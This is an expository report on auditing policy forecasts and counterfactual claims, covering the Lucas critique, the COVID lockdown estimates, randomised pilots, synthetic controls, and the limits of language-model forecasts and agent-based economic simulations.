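Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, show how much policy advice can depend on what people expect. They asked which path of interest rates the Federal Reserve should have chosen at the start of 2006, using only data up to the end of 2005. When they assumed that each move would surprise the public, they calculated that rates should have been much higher than they were. But this required large surprises for several quarters in a row, and people would very likely have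 come to expect them. When they assumed that the Fed announced the path in advance, the usual method, which treats estimated effects as exact, gave a path with a different shape and sign. A method that allowed for uncertainty about the effects recommended an initial tightening followed by some easing in both cases. An auditor should therefore check whether the model would still recommend the same option under other plausible estimates.

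### Whether AI changes the matter

Lucas's argument applies however the analyst finds θ. If people expected 2% inflation throughout the training data, neither a neural network nor a straight line can learn the effect of changing expectations. A forest of decision trees, like the ECB's inflation model, does worse because it can only forecast within the range of past outcomes. If it were trained on data from the invented country, where inflation was always between 2% and 3%, it could never forecast 7%.

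If the training data include countries where expectations did shift, a flexible model might learn how behaviour changes with the policy regime, which Lucas said was the real task for economists. This would work only if the proposed policy resembled regimes in the data and the model could separate the effects of those regimes from those of the crises that often prompt them.

Unlike the older models, language models have been trained on Lucas's work and many histories of the 1970s. If an official asked one about holding unemployment at 3%, it would probably predict rising inflation. It may have reached that prediction by reasoning, or it may be repeating the most common account. If it is only repeating, it is more likely to be wrong when a case departs from that account.

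Direct tests of AI models across real changes in policy regime are hard to find. The Czech National Bank's comparison covered an inflation surge that may have been in both language models' training data. *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal, 2026) placed a language model inside six simulated economies and judged its policies by their simulated results. Those results can't show whether the model would predict a change in how real people behave.

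Any current language model has been trained on accounts of what Volcker did after 1979, so a fair historical test would need a model trained only on text from before the break. There are also few breaks to test on. Estrella and Fuhrer considered three possible break dates in 32 years of American data, and even if a model forecast well after all three, that would be weak evidence that it would do so after a fourth.

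An auditor can at least use invented economies to test whether a system is reciting the textbook story. She could give it the inflation formula above and ask for five years of forecasts with unemployment at 3%. In half of the cases, she would add that people expect inflation to match last year's rate, so the right answer is 3%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 7%. In the other half, she would add that people trust the central bank and keep expecting 2%, so the right answer is 3% every year. A system that is reciting will forecast rising inflation in both. She could then disguise the problem by replacing inflation and unemployment with, for example, rents and empty flats. A system that passes can follow the consequences of an assumption about expectations, but in a real case someone must still find out what people expect.

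### What to ask a supplier

Before relying on a forecast for a new policy, an official could put these questions to the supplier:

- Which past policies in the training data most resemble this one, and in what ways do they differ? If subsidy A will last for one year and every subsidy in the data was permanent, the forecast is an extrapolation.
- How large were the system's errors after earlier changes in policy, when it had learned only from data before the change? The supplier should give them year by year. In the invented country the error was zero in the first year and 4 points in the fifth, so a short test would have missed the problem.
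- Which behaviour does the forecast assume will stay the same? For a wage subsidy, this might be how long employers keep new staff, or how often they replace existing workers with subsidised ones.
- How does the forecast change if the policy is temporary instead of permanent, or if the government announces it six months early? A system that gives the same answer each time is probably ignoring expectations.
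- How do the size and duration of the policy compare with past changes? A small change that lasts for years may be further from past experience than a large one that lasts a month.
- What would be the first sign that an important relationship had broken down? In the invented country, a survey at the start of year 2 would have found people expecting 3% inflation instead of 2%, a year before the official figures showed that the forecast was wrong.

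## Testing claims about policies that were not adopted

Suppose the ministry pays subsidy A and the employment rate then falls by half a point. The supplier, who forecast that A would add 1.0 point, can reply that the rate would otherwise have fallen by 1.5 points. If the rate had risen by 2 points, the supplier could have taken credit for half of that. The ministry can't observe what the rate would have been without the subsidy, and whatever happens to employment, some value of that unobserved rate makes the forecast exactly right. The opposition can just as easily claim that employment would have done better without the subsidy.

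The outcome alone therefore can't confirm or refute the claim that "it would have been worse without us". The claim becomes partly testable once its author says what "without us" means and what else should be true if the claim is right. If employment would have fallen by 1.5 points without the subsidy, for example, it should have fallen by about that much in similar places that didn't pay one. The statistician Andrew Gelman writes in *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021) that a pandemic lockdown has an effect only compared with some alternative, and that if people are already staying at home, an order to stay there may change little.

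### The Imperial College estimates

On 16 March 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*. They used a simulation to project about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments did nothing and people didn't change their behaviour. The British figure depends mostly on how many others each infected person infects at first (2.4) and the share of infected people who die (about 0.9%). At that rate of spread, the epidemic eventually reaches 81% of the population. For 65 million people, that makes about 470,000 deaths, close to the result of the full simulation.

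Ferguson and colleagues called this scenario unlikely and thought people would very probably change their behaviour even without government orders. Britain locked down a week later. The forecast of 510,000 deaths depended on a condition that was never met, so no later count of deaths could show whether it was right.

A second Imperial estimate was retrospective. Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, used deaths in 11 countries up to 4 May to work out how many people had been infected and when. From this they estimated the reproduction number R, the average number of people each infected person infects. They then simulated the epidemic with R held at its starting level and compared the deaths in the two cases. They concluded that government measures had averted 3.1 million deaths (range 2.8 to 3.5 million).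 NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020) puts the British share at 470,000.

Such an estimate depends heavily on what R would have been without the measures. The table starts with 1,000 new infections and ignores immunity.

| R | New infections after five rounds of transmission |
|---|---|
| 3.8 (average estimate before the measures) | 792,000 |
| 2.0 | 32,000 |
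| 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 0.66 (average estimate for early May) | 125 |

The death figures are evidence for the first and last rows, but nobody observed R in April 2020 without the measures. In this example, the measures prevented about 25 times as many infections if R would otherwise have stayed at 3.8 as they did if frightened people would have reduced it to 2.0 on their own.

Flaxman and colleagues acknowledged this, calling the scenario without interventions "illustrative only" because ignoring voluntary changes in behaviour would overstate deaths and ignoring overwhelmed hospitals would understate them. But Flaxman said in Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths* that it was clear the measures "have saved about 3.1 million lives".

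### The criticism and the reply

Pawson (2020), in *The coronavirus response*, objected that both Imperial models compared two hypothetical scenarios, not inaction with real action. Other critics pointed out that Flaxman and colleagues let R change only on days when a government introduced a measure, so their model had to attribute the effect of any voluntary change in behavior to one of those measures. Governments also introduced most of their measures within a few weeks of one another. The model couldn't separate the effects of most of them, but it attributed an 81% reduction in transmission to lockdowns.

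Sweden never had a full lockdown, yet R fell below 1 there too. The model could fit this because it allowed the last measure in each country to have its own effect. When critics reran the published code, it estimated that banning public events reduced transmission by 71% in Sweden but by less than 2% in the other ten countries. It is hard to believe that the ban worked so well only in the one country without a lockdown. More likely, the fall had several causes and the model attributed it to the last measure.

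Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) report in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* that when the model for England let R vary smoothly instead of in steps, the estimated peak in infections came before the first lockdown, not on its eve. A survey of when symptoms began in a random sample of people with antibodies gave a similar result. *The SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic in High Income Countries Such as Canada*, a review that argues against lockdowns, reports a larger discrepancy. When Colombo and colleagues allowed people to differ in their susceptibility or number of contacts, they estimated 132,400 lives saved instead of 3.1 million.

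Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020) made a weaker criticism in a commentary that shares the original paper's title. They objected that R must fall by itself as people become immune. But Flaxman and colleagues estimated that only about 4% of the population had been infected by May. In a simple model, that would lower R by about 4%, far less than the 82% fall they were trying to explain.

In December 2020, several of the Imperial researchers defended the work in *Semi-Mechanistic Bayesian modeling of COVID-19 with Renewal Processes* (Bhatt, Ferguson and colleagues, 2020). They wrote that the "subsequent course of the epidemic" had borne out their estimates of the impact of lockdown. They accepted that it is hard to separate the effects of government measures from those of changes in people's movements, and that modellers must fix some numbers in advance, such as the share of infected people who die.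 A month later, Flaxman told Gelman that there had been so many second and third lockdowns that anyone could see their effects with the naked eye, and gave Ireland as an example.

Repeated lockdowns are better evidence than a single one, and they support the claim that lockdowns reduce infections. Even Wood and colleagues think their results are consistent with lockdowns making waves subside faster. But later waves can't confirm the figure of 3.1 million, because nobody saw a European country go through spring 2020 with R at 3.8. In *A cuckoo COVID coincidence?*, Chalmers and Lonergan (2020) doubted that anyone would ever prove that lockdowns had changed the course of the epidemic. They also thought it a large leap to conclude from Sweden's figures that social distancing measures had only a minor effect.

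The Imperial team later considered a less extreme counterfactual. *Comparing the responses of the UK, Sweden and Denmark to COVID-19* (Mishra, Scott and colleagues, 2021) estimated what would have happened if each country had adopted another's policies. At least one country had actually tried each policy, but the comparison still requires assumptions about how Britons would have behaved under Swedish rules.

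### A reform without a pilot

Epidemiologists in March 2020 had no time for a trial. Britain's Ministry of Justice had more time when it launched Transforming Rehabilitation, the payment-by-results probation reform mentioned earlier, in 2014, but it ran no pilot, even though probation staff objected to the reform. Gilbert recounts that the £3.7 billion programme split the probation service in two and gave 21 private companies the low- and medium-risk cases. The ministry forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits. In 2016, a parliamentary committee warned that the payment model couldn't work.

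The share of offenders who reoffended then fell slightly, but the number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22%. A contractor could cite the first figure and a critic the second. If the share had fallen from 50% to 49%, and reoffenders had previously committed 4 new offences each, new offences among 100 offenders would have risen from 200 to 239.

Gilbert calls the reform a predictable failure, and the £467 million cost of ending the contracts early is hard to dismiss. But neither the rise in reoffending nor the fall in the share of offenders who reoffended shows what the reform caused, because there was no comparison group under the old system. A defender can argue that crime would have risen more without the reform. A pilot would have provided that group, but reoffending data take two years to arrive, and many ministers leave office sooner.

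### Randomised pilots

In a randomised pilot, the government draws lots to decide which places or people get the policy. The rest form a comparison group, which shows what would have happened without the policy, apart from chance differences that the government can calculate.

Suppose the ministry pays subsidy A in 50 randomly chosen districts and compares them with 50 others. Employment rates differ between districts for many reasons, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The standard error of the estimated effect, a measure of how far chance alone typically moves it, is

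2 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.4 points.

The usual rule is that the ministry can be fairly confident of an effect if the estimate is at least two standard errors, or 0.8 points, from zero. The forecast effect is 1.0 point, or 2.5 standard errors. If that is the true effect, the estimate from a pilot of this size will exceed 0.8 points only about 69% of the time.

The pilot is too imprecise to distinguish an effect of 1.0 points from one of 0.6, because the two differ by only one standard error. Even if the estimate were exactly 1.0, the range would run from 0.2 to 1.8 points, or from 8,000 to 72,000 jobs if the ministry extended the subsidy to the whole country. The minister originally asked whether to believe in a difference of 16,000 jobs between A and B, which is much smaller than the width of that range.

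To answer it, the ministry should compare A with B directly. For the 0.4-point difference to equal two standard errors, the standard error must be 0.2, which requires 200 districts with each subsidy:

2 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.2 points.

Even then, if the true difference is 0.4 points, the estimate has only a 50% chance of reaching two standard errors. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 390 districts for each subsidy, and many countries don't have 780 districts. Reducing the spread lowers the number of districts needed. If adjusting for each district's employment rate in the previous year halves the spread from 2 points to 1, then 50 districts for each subsidy provide as much information as 200 did before.

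A pilot can also provide evidence against a forecast. If the estimate for A were 0.1 points, the range would be from −0.7 to 0.9, and the forecast of 1.0 would fall outside it. An estimate of 0.5 would be compatible with no effect, with 0.6 and with 1.0. Officials might report such a result as "no significant effect", and newspapers might then wrongly report that the subsidy doesn't work. After a study of ten countries found no clear benefit from strict lockdowns over milder measures, Flaxman complained to Gelman that people were treating a lack of evidence for an effect as evidence of no effect.

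A subsidy may also have different effects nationwide than in 50 districts. Employers in pilot districts may hire people who would otherwise have found work in the comparison districts. This would raise employment in one group and lower it in the other, so the estimated effect would be too large. A national subsidy might also push up wages or require higher taxes, and no comparison between districts would show these effects.

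### Staggered introduction

Ministers who refuse to deny a subsidy to half the country may agree to introduce it gradually. If the government draws lots to decide which districts start in January and which start a year later, the later districts serve as the comparison group for that year. The 21 probation areas could also have started in random order, although with so few areas, evaluators could have detected only a large effect.

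A staggered introduction can refute a forecast about the first year but not one about the third, because by then every district has the subsidy. Employers who know the subsidy is coming may also delay hiring until it arrives. If subsidy A raises employment by 0.6 points in the early districts while waiting lowers it by 0.3 points in the later ones, the measured difference is 0.9 points, 50% more than the true effect. The ministry can check for this by looking for a drop in vacancies in the later districts just before they receive the subsidy.

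If officials choose the order themselves and start with the districts that need help most, they lose most of the design's benefit. They can't tell whether those districts improved because of the subsidy or because bad years tend to be followed by better ones.

### Comparison groups and synthetic controls

Once a government has adopted a policy nationwide, it has to look abroad for a comparison. There may be no single country similar enough, so economists combine several into a synthetic control, a weighted average that matched the adopting country before the policy began.

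Suppose that employment was 70% in the ministry's country before subsidy A, 68% in one neighbouring country and 74% in another. An average that gives the first neighbour two-thirds of the weight and the second one-third would also be 70%. A year later the rates are 70.7% at home, 67.5% in the first neighbour and 74.1% in the second. The synthetic control is then

(2 × 67.5 + 74.1) ÷ 3 = 69.7%,

so the estimated effect of the subsidy is 1.0 point. A real analysis would match the countries over many years and on other characteristics, since two countries can have the same average rate for one year by accident.

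The ministry can test this estimate by pretending that each of, say, 19 other countries introduced the subsidy that year and repeating the calculation. If five of them show a gap of 1.0 point or more, the ministry's result is unremarkable. If none does, a gap as large as the ministry's would occur by chance about one time in 20, which is the strongest evidence this test can give with 20 countries. But the test can't rule out that another event caused the gap, such as a new factory or an election that affected only the ministry's country that year.

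Economists have used synthetic controls to estimate what would have happened if Sweden had locked down. *The lockdown effect* explains that comparing infections before and after a lockdown isn't enough, because infections also slow as fewer people remain to be infected and as frightened people avoid one another. *Assessing alternative indicators for Covid-19 policy evaluation, with a counterfactual for Sweden* adds that a single indicator, such as recorded infections, can be misleading, and that agreement between several indicators is much stronger evidence. Bhatt told Gelman that early in the pandemic, South Korea tested widely while Britain tested only suspected cases in hospital, so their recorded infections measured different things. For the subsidy, the ministry could check whether hours worked and payroll tax receipts rose along with employment.

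Software companies now offer to find such comparisons automatically. Doughnut Economics Action Lab's *Can AI-based tools help evaluate policy impacts?* describes a tool called ORB that searches the web for similar projects in other cities and gives a range for a policy's expected impact. An official using it should ask how those cities measured their results, because before-and-after figures don't show what a project caused.

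### Predictions that can fail early

A forecast of what a policy will achieve usually implies other things that officials can observe within months, and checking these can refute the forecast more easily than confirm it. For subsidy A to create 40,000 jobs, employers must claim it for at least about 40,000 hires. If they have claimed it for only 10,000 by the end of the year, the ministry can tell without a comparison group that the forecast is almost certainly wrong. If they have claimed it for 60,000, the forecast may be right, but employers might have hired all 60,000 people without the subsidy.

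A test of a claim about what would have happened under a different policy is useful only if a rival explanation predicts a different result. Wood and colleagues give an example that fails this requirement. In many countries, recorded cases and deaths rose until the government imposed a lockdown and then fell. But governments lock down only while cases or deaths are still rising, and every wave ends eventually, so the same pattern would appear even if lockdowns did not help end the waves. Cases and deaths also lag infections by a week or more, so new infections may already have been falling when a lockdown began.

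They suggest two more demanding tests, both from cases where a government didn't lock down. In the first, an early Imperial projection put first-wave deaths in Sweden at about 35,000 under the scenario closest to what Sweden did, and there were fewer than 6,000. In the second, scientific advisers to the British government suggested in December 2021 that a fourth lockdown was urgently needed against the omicron variant. The government declined, and the number of hospital patients was below the main projections. The actual number was within the range of one scenario, near the bottom, in which omicron was only a tenth as severe as the previous variant, but Wood and colleagues say the advisers didn't present that scenario as credible.

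These failures are stronger evidence about the models than any number of successful forecasts of what happens during a lockdown. But they don't show which part of a model was wrong. Swedes may have reduced their contacts more than the scenario assumed, in which case the assumptions about behaviour were wrong but those about the virus may have been right. An auditor should ask suppliers to write down such predictions in advance, including what would happen if the government rejected their advice, because ministers sometimes do.

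### Stating what the data leave open

When none of these methods gives a single credible answer, an analyst can calculate the range of effects consistent with the evidence. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, which starts with no assumptions and adds them one at a time to show how much each one narrows the range. In the subsidy example, employment rose from 70.0% to 70.7%.

| Assumption about employment without the subsidy | Possible effect, in percentage points |
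|---|---|
| None | −29.3 to +70.7 |
| It would have changed by at most 1.5 points | −0.8 to +2.2 |
| It would have changed by between −0.5 and +0.1 points, as in the two neighbouring countries | +0.6 to +1.2 |

The first range is useless, though it is the only one nobody can dispute. The second is consistent with the claims of both supporters and opponents of the subsidy. The third rules out the claim that A did nothing, but only for readers who accept that the country would have done the same as its neighbours. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which assumption is wrong.

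Bounds would also have improved the debate about lockdowns. The range of 2.8 to 3.5 million deaths averted covers only the uncertainty within one model. Another model gave 132,400. The gap between the two models is far wider than that range, so a minister who sees only the range will greatly overestimate how much scientists know.

### How well AI predicts experiments

Pilots are slow and expensive, so a ministry may ask a language model to predict their results instead. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the respondents in 70 American survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and at 0.90 for experiments that hadn't been published when the model was trained. A high correlation shows that the model ranked the effects well, but its predictions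 could still all have been twice the real size.

A year later, *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested an automated system on 276 field experiments, which study people's behaviour in real settings. The system predicted the results with 78% accuracy, but was much less accurate on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The experiments came from well-known economics papers, so some of the results may have been in the training data.

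The best evidence on how well AI forecasts the size of effects is *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, November 2026). Vivalt gave researchers' published plans for their experiments to language models without web access, and compared the forecasts with results first released after each model's training data ended. Her main sample has 1,459 effects from 36 papers. For the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, she could use 862 effects from 21 papers. Its forecasts missed by a median of 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome. Their mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The model's 80% ranges contained the result about 80% of the time, and were wider for effects that were harder to predict.

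This is real skill, but it may not be enough to choose between A and B. For a yes-or-no outcome such as having a job, the standard deviation is √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the share of people with jobs. If p is 70%, the standard deviation is 46 percentage points, so an error of 0.053 standard deviations is 2.4 points, while the forecasts for A and B differ by 0.4 points. The model's errors may be smaller for policies with small effects, and any error shared by both subsidy forecasts would cancel out in the comparison. A supplier who relies on Vivalt's results should have to show that this is true for employment policies.

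Predicting what people will do also seems to be harder than predicting what they will say. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested three small, older models on an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw either one of 11 messages about climate change or no message. The models' estimates of the messages' effects were wrong by about 9 percentage points on average, roughly twice the error of simple regressions. The errors were larger for an actual task than for beliefs or support for policies. Among the human participants, belief in climate change was only weakly correlated with doing the task (0.11), but in one model's simulated answers the correlation was 0.39. A model that makes the same mistake about employers would overestimate how many of those who welcome a subsidy will hire someone because of it.

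It is much less clear that any of this skill carries over to national policies. Of the 39 papers that Vivalt first collected, 37 used randomised designs, and the other two examined school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with food assistance. She had a model draw 14,103 questions from the research plans, but only about a tenth reached her main sample, mostly because the papers reported no matching result. A minister's announcement is also usually vaguer than a research plan, and Vivalt found that forecasts were more accurate when the plans were longer. Even a perfect forecast of a pilot would miss the displaced workers, higher wages and higher taxes that the pilot does not capture.

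The ministry could still use such forecasts to choose which versions of a subsidy to pilot, and seal the forecasts until the results arrive. It could also test a more direct use. Vivalt cites work by Chetty and colleagues (2026), who use "digital twins" to predict what would have happened to people in job-training programmes without the training. The ministry could check such predictions for its own jobseekers against the 50 comparison districts, before anyone used them where no comparison group exists.

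## Validating simulated economies and populations

A ministry that can't run a pilot of subsidy A could ask a supplier to simulate one with AI employers and jobseekers. Simulated people can react to one another as well as to the policy, so a good simulation might capture the displaced workers and higher wages that a pilot in 50 districts would miss. But the result would depend on thousands of invented decisions and on the rules that turn them into an employment rate, and the ministry needs to know which produced it.

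### How a simulated economy works

*EconAgent* (2023) introduced an economy in which a language model plays the households. *EconAI* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that works in much the same way. Each household has a short persona with a name, an age and an occupation. The ages follow US census figures for people aged 18 to 60, and the wages match US tax filings. The program gives the language model the household's income and savings, the price of goods, the unemployment rate, the interest rate and relevant memories from earlier months. The model returns the household's willingness to work and the share of its income it will spend.

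Ordinary code does the rest. It adds up the hours worked to calculate output, adds up the spending to calculate demand, and compares demand with the supply of goods:

imbalance = (demand − supply) ÷ the larger of the two.

If households want 110 units and only 100 are available, the imbalance is 10 ÷ 110, or about 9%. Prices and wages then rise by random amounts, up to limits that depend on the imbalance. The code also collects taxes, shares out the revenue and sets the interest rate by a formula.

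An auditor should list these rules before looking at any results, because a simulation can't provide evidence for something its programmers built in. In EconAI, for example, the language model rates each household's economic mood, and a formula then makes gloomy households spend less and work more. If gloom deepens a recession in EconAI, that result follows from the formula, so the ministry can't treat it as evidence about real households.

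Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, rebuilt EconAgent, a simulated economy in which a language model makes the workers' decisions. The original reproduced Okun's law, the tendency of output to fall when unemployment rises, with a correlation of −0.92. When Itkin replaced the language model with workers who tossed a coin each month to decide whether to work, the correlation was even stronger, at −0.998. Output in EconAgent depends almost entirely on how many people work, so the simulation would reproduce the law however workers made their decisions.

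EconAgent also produced a Phillips curve, with a correlation of −0.62 between unemployment and inflation. The programmers didn't build this relationship in, but it depends heavily on the prompt. Itkin collected decisions from the language model DeepSeek, fitted simple models to them, and simulated economies of 100 agents that used these simple models in place of DeepSeek. The table gives the resulting correlations.

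| | Plain description of inflation | Stronger description of inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers at once | −0.43 | +0.04 |
| Model reasons first | −0.73 | −0.66 |

A minister who asked whether lower unemployment would come with higher inflation could therefore get a clear yes or an inconclusive answer, depending on the prompt's wording. With a short prompt, the correlation also depended on the number of agents, going from −0.34 with 20 agents to −0.61 with 500.

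Simulated households can also handle money very differently from real ones. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 agents in a model of a Nepalese tourist town and gave a random 20 of them a cash grant. After two simulated weeks, the recipients had spent 3–4% of it, compared with 20–50% for real households. Estimates for real households usually cover a few months, which may explain part of the gap. The study also compared a quiet town with one that had 12 times as many tourist arrivals. Business revenue was 4.6 times as high in the busier town, but wages were almost the same.

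These errors would matter when testing a subsidy. In the simplest textbook model, one extra unit of income eventually generates 1 ÷ (1 − share spent) units of total income. If people spend 35% of each windfall, the total is 1.54, and if they spend 4%, it is 1.04. A ministry that tested a stimulus in this town would conclude that it had almost no knock-on effects. Replacing the language model changed every outcome that Regmi and colleagues measured, so the ministry might also get a different answer after the supplier next upgrades the model.

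### Testing a message on simulated citizens

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, uses simulated people for a more modest purpose, testing draft announcements. Its *Before It Goes Public*, from September 2026, describes an app called Echo. An officer pastes in a draft, and AI personas respond as different kinds of Singaporean might. The developers gave the personas transcripts of real focus groups so that their objections would come from what people had actually said.

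The team tried Echo on the announcement of a three-year, $2 billion scheme, much like subsidy A, to help employers raise low wages. One persona, a small-business owner, objected to the cost, the regulatory burden and the effect on staffing. Another, a "critical intellectual", asked what would change once the funding ended. The invented ministry would want to hear both objections before making its own announcement.

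The ministry can't learn from Echo how many employers share an objection, and GovTech Singapore doesn't claim otherwise. GovTech calls the output "hypotheses, not conclusions" and wants officers to use it to prepare better focus groups, not to hold fewer of them. An agency could test whether Echo helps officers prepare by having half of them list likely objections on their own and half use Echo, then counting how many of the objections raised in the later focus groups were on each list.

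### How developers check their simulations

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 studies that used interacting language-model agents to simulate people. In 15, the only validation was a subjective judgement that the results looked plausible, and in another 7 this was the main form of validation. The judges were the researchers, paid online workers or, in several studies, another language model. The review also counted loosely matching a well-known social pattern as subjective validation.

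Even the studies that used real data often tested the wrong thing. For example, researchers studying how a change to a social network's algorithm would affect its users checked whether the simulated posts read like real ones. Larooij and Törnberg argue that they should have checked when and how users react to one another. None of the studies thoroughly tested how much the results depended on the settings, and most relied on a single run.

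The review covers work published up to March 2025, and Larooij and Törnberg partly excuse the weak testing because the field was young. Several projects from 2026 have compared their simulations with real records, with mixed results.

### Predicting dated policy decisions

In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) built a test called PolicyCast from 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses. A language model receives evidence that predates each decision and predicts whether the policy will pass, whom it will affect, and whether they will gain or lose. The table shows the results for 99 bills, of which 38 passed. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of passed bills and the share of failed bills that the method predicted correctly.

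| Basis of the prediction | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chance | 0.50 |
| Text of the bill | 0.80 |
| Only whether the bill is before the US Congress | 0.86 |
| Text of the bill and earlier events | 0.89 |
| Combined views of several agents | 0.96 |

A language model given the bill's text did worse than a rule that ignored it. Leakage could explain the agents' high score of 0.96, because they used models trained after 64% of the bills.

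To predict who would gain or lose, PolicyCast also compared giving each kind of stakeholder its own agent with using a single prompt for all of them. The single prompt scored 0.07 to 0.12 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 with each of three language models, all from 2024 or earlier. Letting the agents read one another's answers and revise their own made almost no difference. The answer key came from a language model's reading of expert analyses, so the test measured agreement with experts rather than actual gains and losses.

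Another experiment suggests that simulated negotiations can mislead because merely mentioning an action can make agents more likely to take it. Agents took a particular action in 5.8% of cases when nobody mentioned it, 35.5% when another agent argued for it, and 40.5% when the prompt just listed it as an option. A ministry that asked simulated employers whether they would use a given subsidy to hire a trainee might increase the number who say yes simply by asking about it.

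### Half a billion simulated people

In *S²-MAS*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) created 500 million household personas from survey data and trained a small language model on 2.9 million examples to predict people's answers to questions about money. The model was right 74.6% of the time on new respondents. Always giving the most common answer to each question was right 71.8% of the time, so the model made about a tenth fewer errors than this simple rule. The 13 other models in the full test were all less accurate than the rule, though several did better than it on a score that gives rare answers as much weight as common ones.

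A larger simulated population doesn't make the answers more accurate. In Li and colleagues' simulation of 12 million households, all 2.4 million whose decision-maker was 65 or older put off a large purchase, whether they could borrow 20,000 yuan or 30,000. In a smaller test, raising the purchase goal and the credit limit by half increased average spending by 17,148 yuan when the prompts were in English, but by only 1,194 yuan when they were in Chinese. Li and colleagues report both problems and advise checking the age pattern against real behaviour before using it to forecast demand.

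Their most useful test for a finance ministry concerns China's income tax cut of October 2018, which was worth an average of 221 yuan per household by the end of the year. They simulated 1,060 real households with and without the cut. The table gives the average error in predicting each household's full-year spending and the simulated effect of the cut on spending.

| Forecaster | Average error (yuan) | Effect of the tax cut on spending (yuan) |
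|---|---|---|
| Larger language model | 51,312 | −904 |
| Smaller language model | 53,990 | +503 |
| Model of a fully rational household | 53,128 | +250 |
| Household's earlier spending, repeated | 52,421 | none |

The larger language model predicted spending most accurately, but it also predicted that households would spend 904 yuan less after gaining 221 yuan from a tax cut. Nobody knows the cut's true effect on these households' spending, but that prediction is hard to believe. An auditor who compared only the models' prediction errors would have chosen this model to advise on the next tax cut.

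### Surveys that no model has seen

One competition at the NeurIPS (2026) machine-learning conference prevents leakage by using unpublished data. SimulacraBench's *Benchmarking AI's Ability to Augment Development Data* (2026) describes three surveys, from the UN refugee agency, UNICEF and the World Bank, with about 40,000 respondents in 14 countries. The respondents include Syrian refugees, people asked about religion and vaccination, and African jobseekers. The organisers run competitors' code on the survey data without an internet connection and return only a score. A system that predicts the overall distribution of answers for every respondent scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. Development submissions closed on 13 November 2026, and the results are still to come.

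The organisers propose using a small human sample to correct the simulation, and don't expect simulated answers to replace surveys. Suppose a simulation of every employer in the country predicts that 60% will claim subsidy A. The ministry then asks 400 randomly chosen employers, and 45% say they will, though the simulation had predicted 61% for the same 400. The simulation was 16 points too high for them, so the corrected national estimate is 44%.

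The corrected estimate is better than one from the 400 answers alone only if the simulation predicts how individual employers differ. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer is about 0.5 when opinion is evenly split. If the simulation's errors for individual employers have a standard deviation of 0.4, the corrected estimate is about as precise as a survey of 600 people. If they have a standard deviation of 0.5, it is no more precise than the 400 answers alone.

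### Too little disagreement

Language models asked to simulate people tend to produce typical ones. The Yale researcher Claudio Novelli calls this the "average persona effect" in an interview with Karpas (2026, *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*). Models imitate average behaviour well but outliers badly, which matters in politics because outliers often change other people's minds. *SimBench* (2025), which combined 20 sets of human answers, found that models trained to follow instructions, as commercial chatbots are, did better than models without that training on questions where people agree, but worse where people differ. The best model scored only 40.8 out of 100, though newer models may do better.

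A simulation can match a population's average and still be wrong about a policy if the simulated people vary too little. Suppose real employers need an average of 5,000 euros to take on an extra worker, with a standard deviation of 2,000 euros. The simulated employers have the same average, but a standard deviation of only 500 euros.

| Subsidy | Real employers who hire | Simulated employers who hire |
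|---|---|---|
| 4,000 euros | 31% | 2% |
| 6,000 euros | 69% | 98% |

The simulation predicts that raising the subsidy from 4,000 to 6,000 euros would lead another 95% of employers to hire, when the real figure would be 38%.

Larooij and Törnberg cite evidence that language models portray social groups as exaggerated stereotypes. Checking only the average for the whole population would miss such errors about minorities, because a 30-point error about a group that makes up 3% of the population changes the average by less than 1 point.

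Some developers respond to criticism of simulated populations by using data from real people. GovTech Singapore uses transcripts of real people, and SimulacraBench would correct the simulation with a human sample. But transcripts can't represent groups that nobody invited to take part, and a random sample of 400 would include only about 12 people from a group that makes up 3% of the population. Novelli would instead restrict how simulations are used. He thinks political parties may use simulated groups for low-risk decisions such as internal brainstorming, but shouldn't use them to understand how voters feel or to decide on an alliance with another party.

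### Searching for the best policy

A simulator can be right on average and still mislead a ministry that uses it to search for the best policy. Suppose ten policies each have a true benefit of 0, and the simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The ten estimates will average about 0, but the ministry will choose the highest, which will be 1.54 on average.

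| Worthless policies compared | Average apparent gain from the best-looking one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points of employment, the best-looking of ten subsidies that create no jobs would appear to create about 25,000, slightly more than the forecast for subsidy B. Running the simulation more times reduces chance errors, but not errors that recur in every run, such as simulated households never spending a windfall.

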